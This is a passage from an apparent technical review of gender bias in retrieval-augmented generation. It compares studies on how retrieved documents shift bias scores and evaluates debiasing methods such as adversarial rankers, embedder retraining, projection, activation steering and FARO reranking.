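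Retrieval lowered the gender score when the model answered directly but raised it when the model reasoned first. When Parihar and Cheng asked the model to reason step by step, the score was 1.85 without retrieval, 2.52 with WikiText-103 and 2.42 with C4. They suggest that reasoning reinforces stereotypes by making the model justify its choice. The prompt also asked the model to cite the documents that supported its answer, and about three-quarters of the words in its explanations appeared in those documents. Without retrieval, the score was lower with reasoning than without it, which would not be explained by reasoning making the model surer of whichever word it chose.

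A second generator, Mistral 7B, showed the opposite effect even without reasoning. Its gender score rose from 0.78 to 1.00 with WikiText-103 and to 1.06 with C4. Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment once and reported no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of either change is noise.

They also tested longer, open-ended text. One test measured how much the emotional tone of Llama's replies varied with the group mentioned in the prompt. For gender, the score fell from 0.49 to 0.36 with WikiText-103 and to 0.44 with C4. Another test compared how often the model used mainly male wording when continuing texts about men and about women. That difference grew from 16.5 to 19.3 with WikiText-103 and shrank slightly to 15.2 with C4. Some difference is natural, since a text about a man usually uses "he".

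### Partly and fully cleaned corpora

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether removing biased documents from a corpus solves the problem of biased answers. They used bge-small-en-v1.5, a small BERT-type embedder, to retrieve the top five documents from corpora with different proportions of biased material, including none.

On BBQ, retrieval increased bias even when the corpus was fully cleaned. Across all types of stereotype, the share of answers the researchers counted as biased rose from 21% to 32% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 34% for GPT-4o mini. They name gender among the categories in which the GPT models consistently became less fair. They attribute the increase in bias to retrieved text making a model more confident, so it answers "unknown" less often.

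How the clean corpus was built probably contributed. Each clean document is a BBQ question with a disambiguated context, followed by the correct answer, which always names one of the people. A prompt with five such documents therefore gives the model five examples in which "unknown" is never right. The shares of biased answers were almost the same with the uncleaned corpus, at 34% for GPT-4o and 33% for GPT-4o mini, which suggests that the features the two corpora shared mattered more than the bias in the uncleaned one. Some of the answers counted as biased may also have been correct, because the count covers disambiguated questions and seems to include any answer that names the target of the stereotype.

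The clearest figures on gender come from a different task, in which models predicted whether American students had scored high or low on the PISA reading test. The documents were records of other students. In the biased version, the researchers changed the records so that every girl had a high score and every boy a low one. For each model, the table shows the percentage-point difference between the shares of girls and boys predicted to have scored high.

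| Generator | No retrieval | Original records | Every girl high, every boy low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.9 | 11.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.2 | 12.1 | 34.5 |
| Nemo | 3.0 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Hu and colleagues treat the original records as the fair corpus, so they count the increase in the middle column as a loss of fairness. But girls score higher than boys on average in PISA reading, and a model that learned this from the records would predict a gap. The predicted gap would be accurate for the groups, though it can still be unfair to a boy who reads well. Among students who actually scored high, the gender difference in correct predictions also grew, from 4.0 to 14.5 points for Qwen3 8B.

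The researchers made the partly cleaned corpora by removing the biased documents about one category, such as gender, and leaving those about another. In ten tests of these corpora with Qwen3 8B, gender bias on BBQ was lower than with the fully cleaned corpus in five, unchanged in three and higher in two. The one large increase, 20.8 points, came from biased documents about socioeconomic status. The other changes were between 2 and 6 points. They are all multiples of about 2.1, so each probably reflects only a few answers. Biased documents about disability made gender answers less fair with GPT-4o but fairer with Qwen3 8B. These results don't show that removing only gender stereotypes is useless.

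### Why the results differ

Differences between the corpora explain much of the disagreement. A sentence that says women can't drive is directly relevant to a question about who drives badly, while a random Wikipedia passage rarely is. By contrast, *CatRAG* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing bias, uses a small corpus of statements written to be balanced, including one that many nurses are men. The effect of a stereotyped corpus is therefore weak evidence of the effect of a balanced or irrelevant one.

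The answer options also affect the measured bias. BBQ lets the model answer "unknown", so retrieval can raise the bias score just by leading the model to pick a person instead. The fill-in-the-blank test has no such option, and its score falls when the model becomes less sure. A distracting document could therefore make the same generator look more biased on BBQ and less biased on the fill-in-the-blank test.

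Even the two studies that use BBQ score it differently. For ambiguous questions, the score that Hu and colleagues use equals Diff-Bias if the model always chooses one of the three options, but they count refusals as unbiased answers. Suppose a model gives 60 "unknown", 10 stereotyped and 10 counter-stereotyped answers, and refuses 20 questions. Diff-Bias is 0, but their score is −12.5, so a model that often refuses looks fairer than a balanced model that always answers.

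The prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues warned the generator about the documents, whereas Parihar and Cheng asked for an answer based on them. Parihar and Cheng's prompt without retrieval lacked that instruction, so the wording changed along with retrieval. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) used five prompts for its BBQ tests because earlier work had found that wording can change the measured bias. A single run with one prompt can't separate the effect of wording from that of the documents.

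The findings are compatible given these differences. Documents that state stereotypes make answers more stereotyped, especially when nothing else in the prompt determines the answer. Ordinary documents have a smaller effect and can raise or lower bias.

### The encoder's own contribution

None of the three studies isolates how the encoder's gender associations affect the answers. Parihar and Cheng used one embedder throughout and found that Llama's responses with more male wording had higher bias scores. They suggest that retrieving more documents about women might help, but they didn't test this by changing what the system retrieved. Hu and colleagues replaced their embedder with word-based retrieval, using a corpus of toxic dialogue. The average toxicity of the replies barely changed, from 0.044 to 0.048 for GPT-4o and from 0.062 to 0.061 for GPT-4o mini, but this test doesn't separate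 gender from other characteristics.

The retriever comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the retriever's effect, because the corpus and the questions stayed the same. Contriever retrieved 10.5 percentage points more stereotyped sentences than the OpenAI embedder. Since the corpus pairs each stereotyped sentence with a counterpart, a retriever with no preference should retrieve the two kinds about equally often, as the OpenAI model and BM25 roughly did. Contriever may therefore favor stereotyped sentences, although the two halves of the corpus could also differ in wording.

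The effect on the answers is probably small. In the experiment with different proportions, replacing a wholly counter-stereotyped corpus with a wholly stereotyped one raised Diff-Bias by 13 or 14 points. If the effect is proportional, a 10.5-point increase in the share of stereotyped sentences would add about 1.4 points. Across the five generators, Diff-Bias averaged 1.7 points higher with Contriever than with the OpenAI embedder. These figures are close, but both are well within the margin of error for a single generator, and comparing two embedders that differ in many ways can't establish that gender associations are the cause. A direct test would be to retrain one embedder to several levels of gender bias, as Kim and colleagues did for questions about famous people, and then ask BBQ questions with a fixed corpus of ordinary text.

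## Reducing gender bias at the retrieval stage

An operator can reduce gender bias in retrieval by retraining the model that ranks the documents or by rearranging its results afterward. Either change can push a useful document out of the top-k, so any loss of relevance matters as much as the reduction in bias. The earliest methods were for cross-encoders, which in a RAG system rerank the documents an embedder has retrieved.

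### Adversarial training

Along with their normalized fairness score, Rekabsaz and colleagues introduced AdvBert, a cross-encoder that learns to ignore gender. An ordinary BERT cross-encoder turns a question and a passage into one vector, and a small network predicts relevance from that vector. AdvBert adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict from the same vector whether the text has a gender lean. The training objective is:

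$$\min_{f,g}\;\max_{h}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{relevance}}(f,g) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversary}}(f,h)\Big]$$

Here f is the encoder, g is the relevance network and h is the adversary. The adversary learns to reduce its own errors, while the encoder learns to keep the relevance errors small and the adversary's errors large. The constant λ controls how much the adversary's errors count in training the encoder. If the adversary does no better than chance, the vector retains little gender information that a network of that kind could use.

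About 79% of the training texts had no gender lean, so an adversary could do fairly well by predicting "no lean" every time, and the encoder would then have little to unlearn. The researchers therefore trained on equal numbers of texts with and without a lean. In a pilot test, deleting gendered words from the questions and passages did not make the rankings fairer.

The table shows results for a four-layer BERT model on the 215 queries for which a gender skew would be socially harmful. nDCG measures the relevance of the top ten passages on a scale from 0 to 1, and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top.

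| Model | Fairness score | nDCG | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.854 | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| AdvBert, fairest version | 0.931 | 0.197 | 0.160 |
| AdvBert, version chosen for fairness and relevance | 0.900 | 0.258 | 0.215 |

The fairest version's nDCG was 22% lower than BERT's. But the researchers had saved 80 versions of this model, with different values of λ and different amounts of training, and some were fairer than BERT without a significant loss of relevance. Much of the fairest version's loss of relevance therefore came from pushing for the highest possible fairness score. With only 215 queries, though, a small loss of relevance could go unnoticed.

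### Gendered passages as negative examples

A ranker learns from passages that answer a question and from negative examples, which are passages assumed not to answer it. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (2022), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues changed only the negative examples. For each question, they took 20 from BM25's top 1,000 passages. Some were the most gendered passages available and the rest were picked at random, so the ranker learned to treat gendered wording as a sign of irrelevance.

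On MS MARCO's standard development questions, relevance did not fall significantly until that share exceeded 60%. At 60%, the MRR of a BERT-base ranker was 0.358, compared with 0.369 for ordinary training. Relevance fell more on the 1,765 non-gendered queries from the first Rank Bias study, where MRR dropped from 0.349 to 0.327 while the fairness score rose from 0.776 to 0.867.

On the 215 queries, the fairness score rose from 0.878 to 0.955 with no loss of MRR. But the yes/no version of ARaB, which compares male and female passages, barely changed, going from 0.0157 to 0.0156. In this case the ranker apparently moved male and female passages down together, so the results became more neutral but not more balanced. With two other base models, ARaB fell by about 28%.

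Bigdeli and colleagues also compared their method with AdvBert, using the four-layer model. Their method had a higher MRR (0.200 against 0.152) and a higher fairness score (0.968 against 0.941), although AdvBert came closer to an even balance of male and female passages. These AdvBert scores resemble those of its fairest version, so the version that preserved relevance would probably have had a higher MRR.

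Other researchers added a penalty for bias to the ranker's training loss. Chen and colleagues cite two such methods from 2022, one by Seyedsalehi and colleagues, and note that methods that retrain a ranker can require a lot of computation or make results fairer but less relevant.

AdvBert and the gendered negative examples both favor gender-neutral passages, so they do little to reduce bias when a user asks for an influential astronomer. For such questions, the system has to change whose biography it retrieves.

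### Retraining the embedder

Kim and colleagues retrained GTE-base to prefer documents about women. For each training question, they searched three large collections with the original question, with a version asking for a female name and with a version asking for a male name. GPT-4o-mini then labeled the documents by gender. Documents about women became positive examples (d⁺) and documents about men became negative ones (d⁻). For one question, the contrastive loss is:

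$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}^+_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}^+_k)/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}^-_j)/\tau}}$$

This is the InfoNCE loss with several positive examples instead of one. Suppose a question has one document about a woman with a cosine of 0.80 and one about a man with a cosine of 0.82. With a temperature of 0.05 (an invented value), the loss is 0.91. If training swaps the two cosines, the loss falls to 0.51. Both documents came from a search for the same question, so they differ little in relevance, and the embedder can lower the loss mainly by using gender.

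Training that continues too long can damage what the embedder already knows about relevance. Kim and colleagues limited the damage in two ways. One was partial fine-tuning, which changes only the last one to four linear layers of the network. The other was weight merging, which retrains the whole network and then averages the old and new parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{retrained}}$$

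If λ is 0.3 and training raises a parameter from 0.20 to 0.30, the parameter's final value is 0.23. The researchers tried five values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9. By also varying the learning rate and the length of training, they produced 60 embedders for gender, each in less than two hours on one graphics processor.

Retraining shifted the embedder's bias on the balanced validation corpus from −0.52 to as high as 1.00, where every top document was about a woman. Light retraining reversed the bias with little loss of accuracy on a small set of factual questions about Wikipedia articles, but heavier retraining reduced accuracy.

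The generators also leaned toward men, so the embedder had to be retrained past neutral to favor women, with an E_b of about 0.35, to produce balanced answers.

The training takes little compute, but the operator must then re-embed every document in the corpus, because vectors from the old model and the new one are not comparable. For a large corpus, re-embedding could take much more compute than the training.

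### Fine-tuning compared with projection

Kim and colleagues also tried projection, which leaves the embedder unchanged and alters only the question's vector. They took the embedding of the word "female", **p**, and multiplied the part of the question's vector that lies along it by a constant α:

$$\mathbf{q}_\alpha = \mathbf{q} + (\alpha-1)\,\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{p}$$

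If α is 1, the question vector stays the same. Setting α to 0 removes its component along "female", and values above 1 move it closer to "female". For example, if both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.70, setting α to 2 raises the cosine to 0.89. The operator can adjust α at any time without changing the stored documents.

Both methods could balance the answers, but projection reduced retrieval quality much more than fine-tuning did. Kim and colleagues measured nDCG at 1, which scores only the top document, on seven tasks from BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests. The original embedder scored 0.526. The fine-tuned embedders that balanced the answers of the six generators scored between 0.519 and 0.528, a loss of at most about 1%. With projection, the score fell by 20% to 0.419 for five of the generators and by 28% to 0.380 for Mistral.

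Projection probably harms retrieval so much because the embedding of "female" contains more than gender. It also reflects what single English words have in common, so moving a question's embedding toward it makes the embedding represent the question's topic less strongly. The test also applied projection to every question, including those unrelated to people. An operator could apply it only to questions at risk of gender bias, though Kim and colleagues point out that identifying those questions is a separate problem.

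The seven tasks cover subjects such as COVID-19 research, nutrition, finance and duplicate questions on Quora. They are a good check on whether fine-tuning damaged the embedder in general, but are less useful for judging relevance on questions about people, which the retraining was meant to affect. A retrained embedder could rank a poorly matching biography of a woman above a well-matching one of a man without changing these scores.

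### Random sampling from the top documents

A further experiment kept the original embedder and drew one document at random from the N highest-ranked, giving better matches a higher chance:

$$P(d_i \mid q) = \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}_j)/\tau}}$$

As τ approaches 0, the system always picks the top document, and higher values make the chances of picking each document more even. Kim and colleagues tried τ values up to 1 with N set to 3 and to 8, and neither the embedder bias nor the output bias changed noticeably.

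The method failed because most of the top eight documents were about men. If six of the eight are about men and two are about women, a perfectly even draw still gives an expected E_b of −0.5. Raising τ further would not help because the draw is already nearly even at τ = 1, where a document with a cosine of 0.85 is only 1.05 times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.80. A much larger N would bring in irrelevant documents, and the generator would tend to rely on its own associations instead. Sampling could at best make the embedder neutral.

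This result is compatible with the work that inspired it, *Towards Fair RAG* (2025) by To Eun Kim and Fernando Diaz, which uses random rankings for a different purpose. According to Zhao and colleagues, that work aims to present relevant items fairly, so that the generator refers to its sources in a balanced way. If eight documents are equally relevant, each should get an eighth of the exposure. This is fair to the people who wrote them, but sampling only evens out exposure among the documents already on the list, so if six of the eight are about men, men still get 75% of the exposure.

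### Steering the embedder's activations

Chen and colleagues used their analysis of attention heads to test a method that needs no training. They ran gender-swapped documents through a retriever, took the average difference between its internal values for the two versions, and used this difference as a steering vector **v**. While the model encodes a text, steering changes an internal value **x** as follows:

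$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The experiments tested values of α from −5 to 5 on 100 documents. One set changed the input embeddings of the gendered words, and another changed the output of the final-layer heads that carry much of the gender signal.

Steering the input embeddings in either direction shrank the score gap between male and female versions, but it could not make the model favor a chosen gender. Adding the same large vector to both "he" and "she" may mask the difference between them, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the effect is more than noise. When they steered the attention heads instead, an α of 5 made the model favor the female versions, and an α of −5 made it favor the male ones.

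The study measured only how scores and preferences changed, so it is unknown how much the steering reduces relevance. There is reason to expect some reduction, since the same heads help match the words of the question. Because the steering acts on the documents, the operator of a working system would also have to re-encode the whole corpus after each change of α. Chen and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

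### Reranking with FARO

Zhao and colleagues leave the embedder alone and choose from its results. Their algorithm, FARO (Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization), starts from the 20 best-matching documents for each question and looks for the selection with the highest total relevance for which the predicted output bias stays within a limit:

$$\max_{x}\sum_{q,i,p}\text{Rel}_{q,i}\,x_{q,i,p} \quad\text{subject to}\quad |R_b| \le 0.1$$

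Here Rel is the cosine similarity between question q and document i, and x is 1 if the system puts that document at position p and 0 otherwise. They predict R_b from the position weights they had already estimated for each generator.

The limit applies to the average over all questions, so the choice for one question depends on the choices for all the others. FARO avoids this difficulty by giving every document a bonus or penalty for its gender. The adjusted score of document i at position p is:

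$$\text{Rel}_{q,i} - \frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a_{q,i}$$

The label a is 1 for a document about a woman and −1 for one about a man, w_p is the generator's sensitivity to position p, and |Q| is the number of questions. A negative μ favors women. For a fixed μ, the algorithm can solve each question separately by finding the assignment of documents to positions with the highest total score. It does this for 81 values of μ between −20 and 20, discards the solutions whose predicted bias exceeds the limit, and keeps the most relevant of the rest.

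In a hypothetical example, a system fills two positions, weighted 0.5 and 0.3, for each of 220 questions. One question has three candidates: two biographies of men with similarities of 0.86 and 0.85, and one of a woman with 0.82. Without an adjustment, the system would pick both men's biographies. With μ at −20, the score of the woman's biography at the first position rises by 0.045 to 0.865, and the best assignment puts it first and the better-matching man's biography second. Total similarity falls from 1.71 to 1.68. In this example, the switch happens once μ drops below −6.6.

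The table shows the output bias on the 220 occupation questions before and after FARO.

| Generator | 2 documents: before | After | Relevance | 5 documents: before | After | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.800 | 0.018 | 0.885 | −0.664 | −0.132 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.755 | −0.018 | 0.830 | −0.482 | −0.091 | 0.953 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.764 | 0.077 | 0.834 | −0.495 | −0.155 | 0.912 |
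| Gemma 2 9B | −0.486 | −0.086 | 0.836 | −0.418 | −0.250 | 0.972 |

With two documents, Llama's choices went from 90% men to a nearly even split. Across 12 cases, including the tests with three documents, the measured bias was within the 0.1 limit in nine. The three failures all involved five documents, where the linear prediction was less accurate for some generators. Linear programming, a standard method, achieved similar relevance but was slower than FARO on large sets of candidates.

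Relevance is scaled so that 1 is the total similarity of the best-matching documents among the 20 candidates and 0 is the total for the worst-matching ones. A score of 0.885 therefore does not mean that the documents kept 88.5% of their relevance. If the best pair adds up to 1.71 and the worst to 1.61, a score of 0.885 corresponds to a total of about 1.70. The similarities also come from GTE-base, the embedder whose retrieval results FARO is correcting. If GTE-base scores biographies of women too low, part of the measured loss is not real. Human judgments of relevance would be a better test.

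The Gemma results are hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often the generators refused to answer after reranking. For gender, Zhao and colleagues also used the same questions to estimate the position weights and to test FARO. They did test the weights on new questions about politics, and the weights still predicted reasonably well.

Under the aggregate limit, the overall bias could be zero while the answers still follow occupational stereotypes. FARO balances the results with the smallest loss of relevance, so it will tend to select women in occupations where their biographies already rank high, such as modeling, and leave most of the engineers male. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the limit does not establish other kinds of fairness. A separate limit for each occupation would prevent this stereotyping, but would probably reduce relevance more because so few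 of the corpus's engineers are women.

### Adding counter-stereotyped text

Two methods from 2026 add text that contradicts stereotypes. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DebiasRAG*, start with a store of biased texts. For each question, the system finds the most similar biased texts, swaps their gendered words to make counter-stereotyped versions and adds these to the ordinary search results. It then discards candidates that are too similar to the biased texts and ranks the rest by:

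$$S(c) = \theta_1\,s_{\text{relevance}}(c) + \theta_2\,s_{\text{distance}}(c)$$

Candidates less similar to the biased texts get a higher distance score, and the two weights add up to 1. These steps partly work against each other because a sentence with its gender words swapped is nearly identical to the original, so an embedder will usually place it close to the text the system is meant to avoid.

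On the gender part of StereoSet, Llama 3 8B chose the stereotyped completion over the counter-stereotyped one 57.7% of the time without retrieval, 58.9% with ordinary RAG and 53.9% with DebiasRAG. The ideal is 50%. The score for choosing a meaningful completion over an unrelated one fell from 99.6 to 92.2, but ordinary RAG caused nearly all of that drop. Answers took 2.0 to 2.4 times as long as without retrieval.

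These results may be too favorable, because Chu and colleagues tuned the ranking weights on questions from StereoSet, which they also used as the test. One of their examples also suggests that DebiasRAG can replace one unsupported continuation with another. Given "My mother came into the house", the original model continued with cooking and cleaning, while the model with DebiasRAG had her drinking beer and playing pool.

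*CatRAG* combines its small corpus of balanced statements with a change to the generator. It removes directions that separate gender terms from the generator's own token embeddings, while trying to keep occupations distinct. The search uses word matching, so no retrieval encoder is involved. In a test on 1,000 BBQ gender questions with a small Llama 3 model, 0 is the ideal bias score:

| Version | Accuracy | Bias score |
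|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9% | 0.63 |
| Retrieval only | 65.3% | 0.24 |
| Changed generator only | 70.5% | 0.15 |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.01 |

Changing the generator helped more than retrieval did, and combining the two worked best. However, some of the improvement with retrieval may come from the prompt, which included an instruction to answer "Not enough information" if the evidence was insufficient. That is the right answer to every ambiguous BBQ question. The paper's main results also give slightly different figures for the original model on gender, an accuracy of 52.3% and a bias score of 0.59.

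Methods that change only the generator can't fix a skewed list of retrieved documents. Training a generator to prefer unstereotyped answers could reduce its own bias, but its answers to open questions about famous people would still mostly follow the documents. Having a model summarize the documents first might remove stereotyped remarks, but it wouldn't change the gender balance of the people described. Kim and colleagues preferred to retrain the embedder partly because it is far smaller than most generators, and partly because fine-tuning a generator can make it lose other abilities.

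### Objections to a deliberate bias toward women

To balance the answers, a retrained embedder has to favor documents about women. Someone could object that this distorts the historical record, because a system that names a woman half the time gives a false impression of who worked in engineering if only 3% of the engineers in the corpus are women. If the system shows its sources, users will also see a list that favors women even when the answers are balanced.

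The objection is fairly weak for an open request to name one person, because neither a woman nor a man is a wrong answer. It is stronger for questions about proportions or typical cases, such as what engineers' lives were like in the nineteenth century, because an even split would mislead.

The original embedder does not reproduce the record either. It returned 22 women on the occupation questions, while a random choice within each occupation would be expected to return about 49. An operator who rejects equal numbers as a goal could use the same methods to aim for 49. In FARO, this would only require replacing the limit on |R_b| with a limit on the distance between R_b and a chosen target. People can reasonably disagree about the target, but an operator who leaves the embedder unchanged is in effect choosing one too.

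A more practical problem is that retraining affects every question the embedder handles, including those with a gendered answer. Retraining it to favor women could improve retrieval for questions about pregnancy but worsen it for questions about prostate cancer or a particular king. BEIR scores barely changed, so severe damage is unlikely, but those scores are averages over general tasks. No one seems to have measured whether retraining lowers an embedder's accuracy on questions whose right answer is a man.

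One solution is to correct the ranking only for open questions about people. This is easier with reranking than with a retrained embedder, because an operator can switch reranking on or off for each question, while using a retrained embedder for only some questions would require a second index of the corpus. The system must also recognize open questions reliably. If a classifier mistakes "Who was the first president of the United States?" for an open question, the reranker could replace the passage that answers it.

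How much deliberate bias an embedder needs also depends on the generator's own bias. Kim and colleagues have no method for choosing the right embedder in advance. They recommend testing candidates on a validation corpus and questions similar to those the system will receive, using a generator that responds to documents as the system's own does. Their six generators needed almost the same correction for gender, so replacing one with another would have made little difference. But if an operator switched to a generator that had no gender bias and followed documents equally closely, an embedder set to 0.35 would produce an output bias of about 0.35, or roughly two women named for every man.
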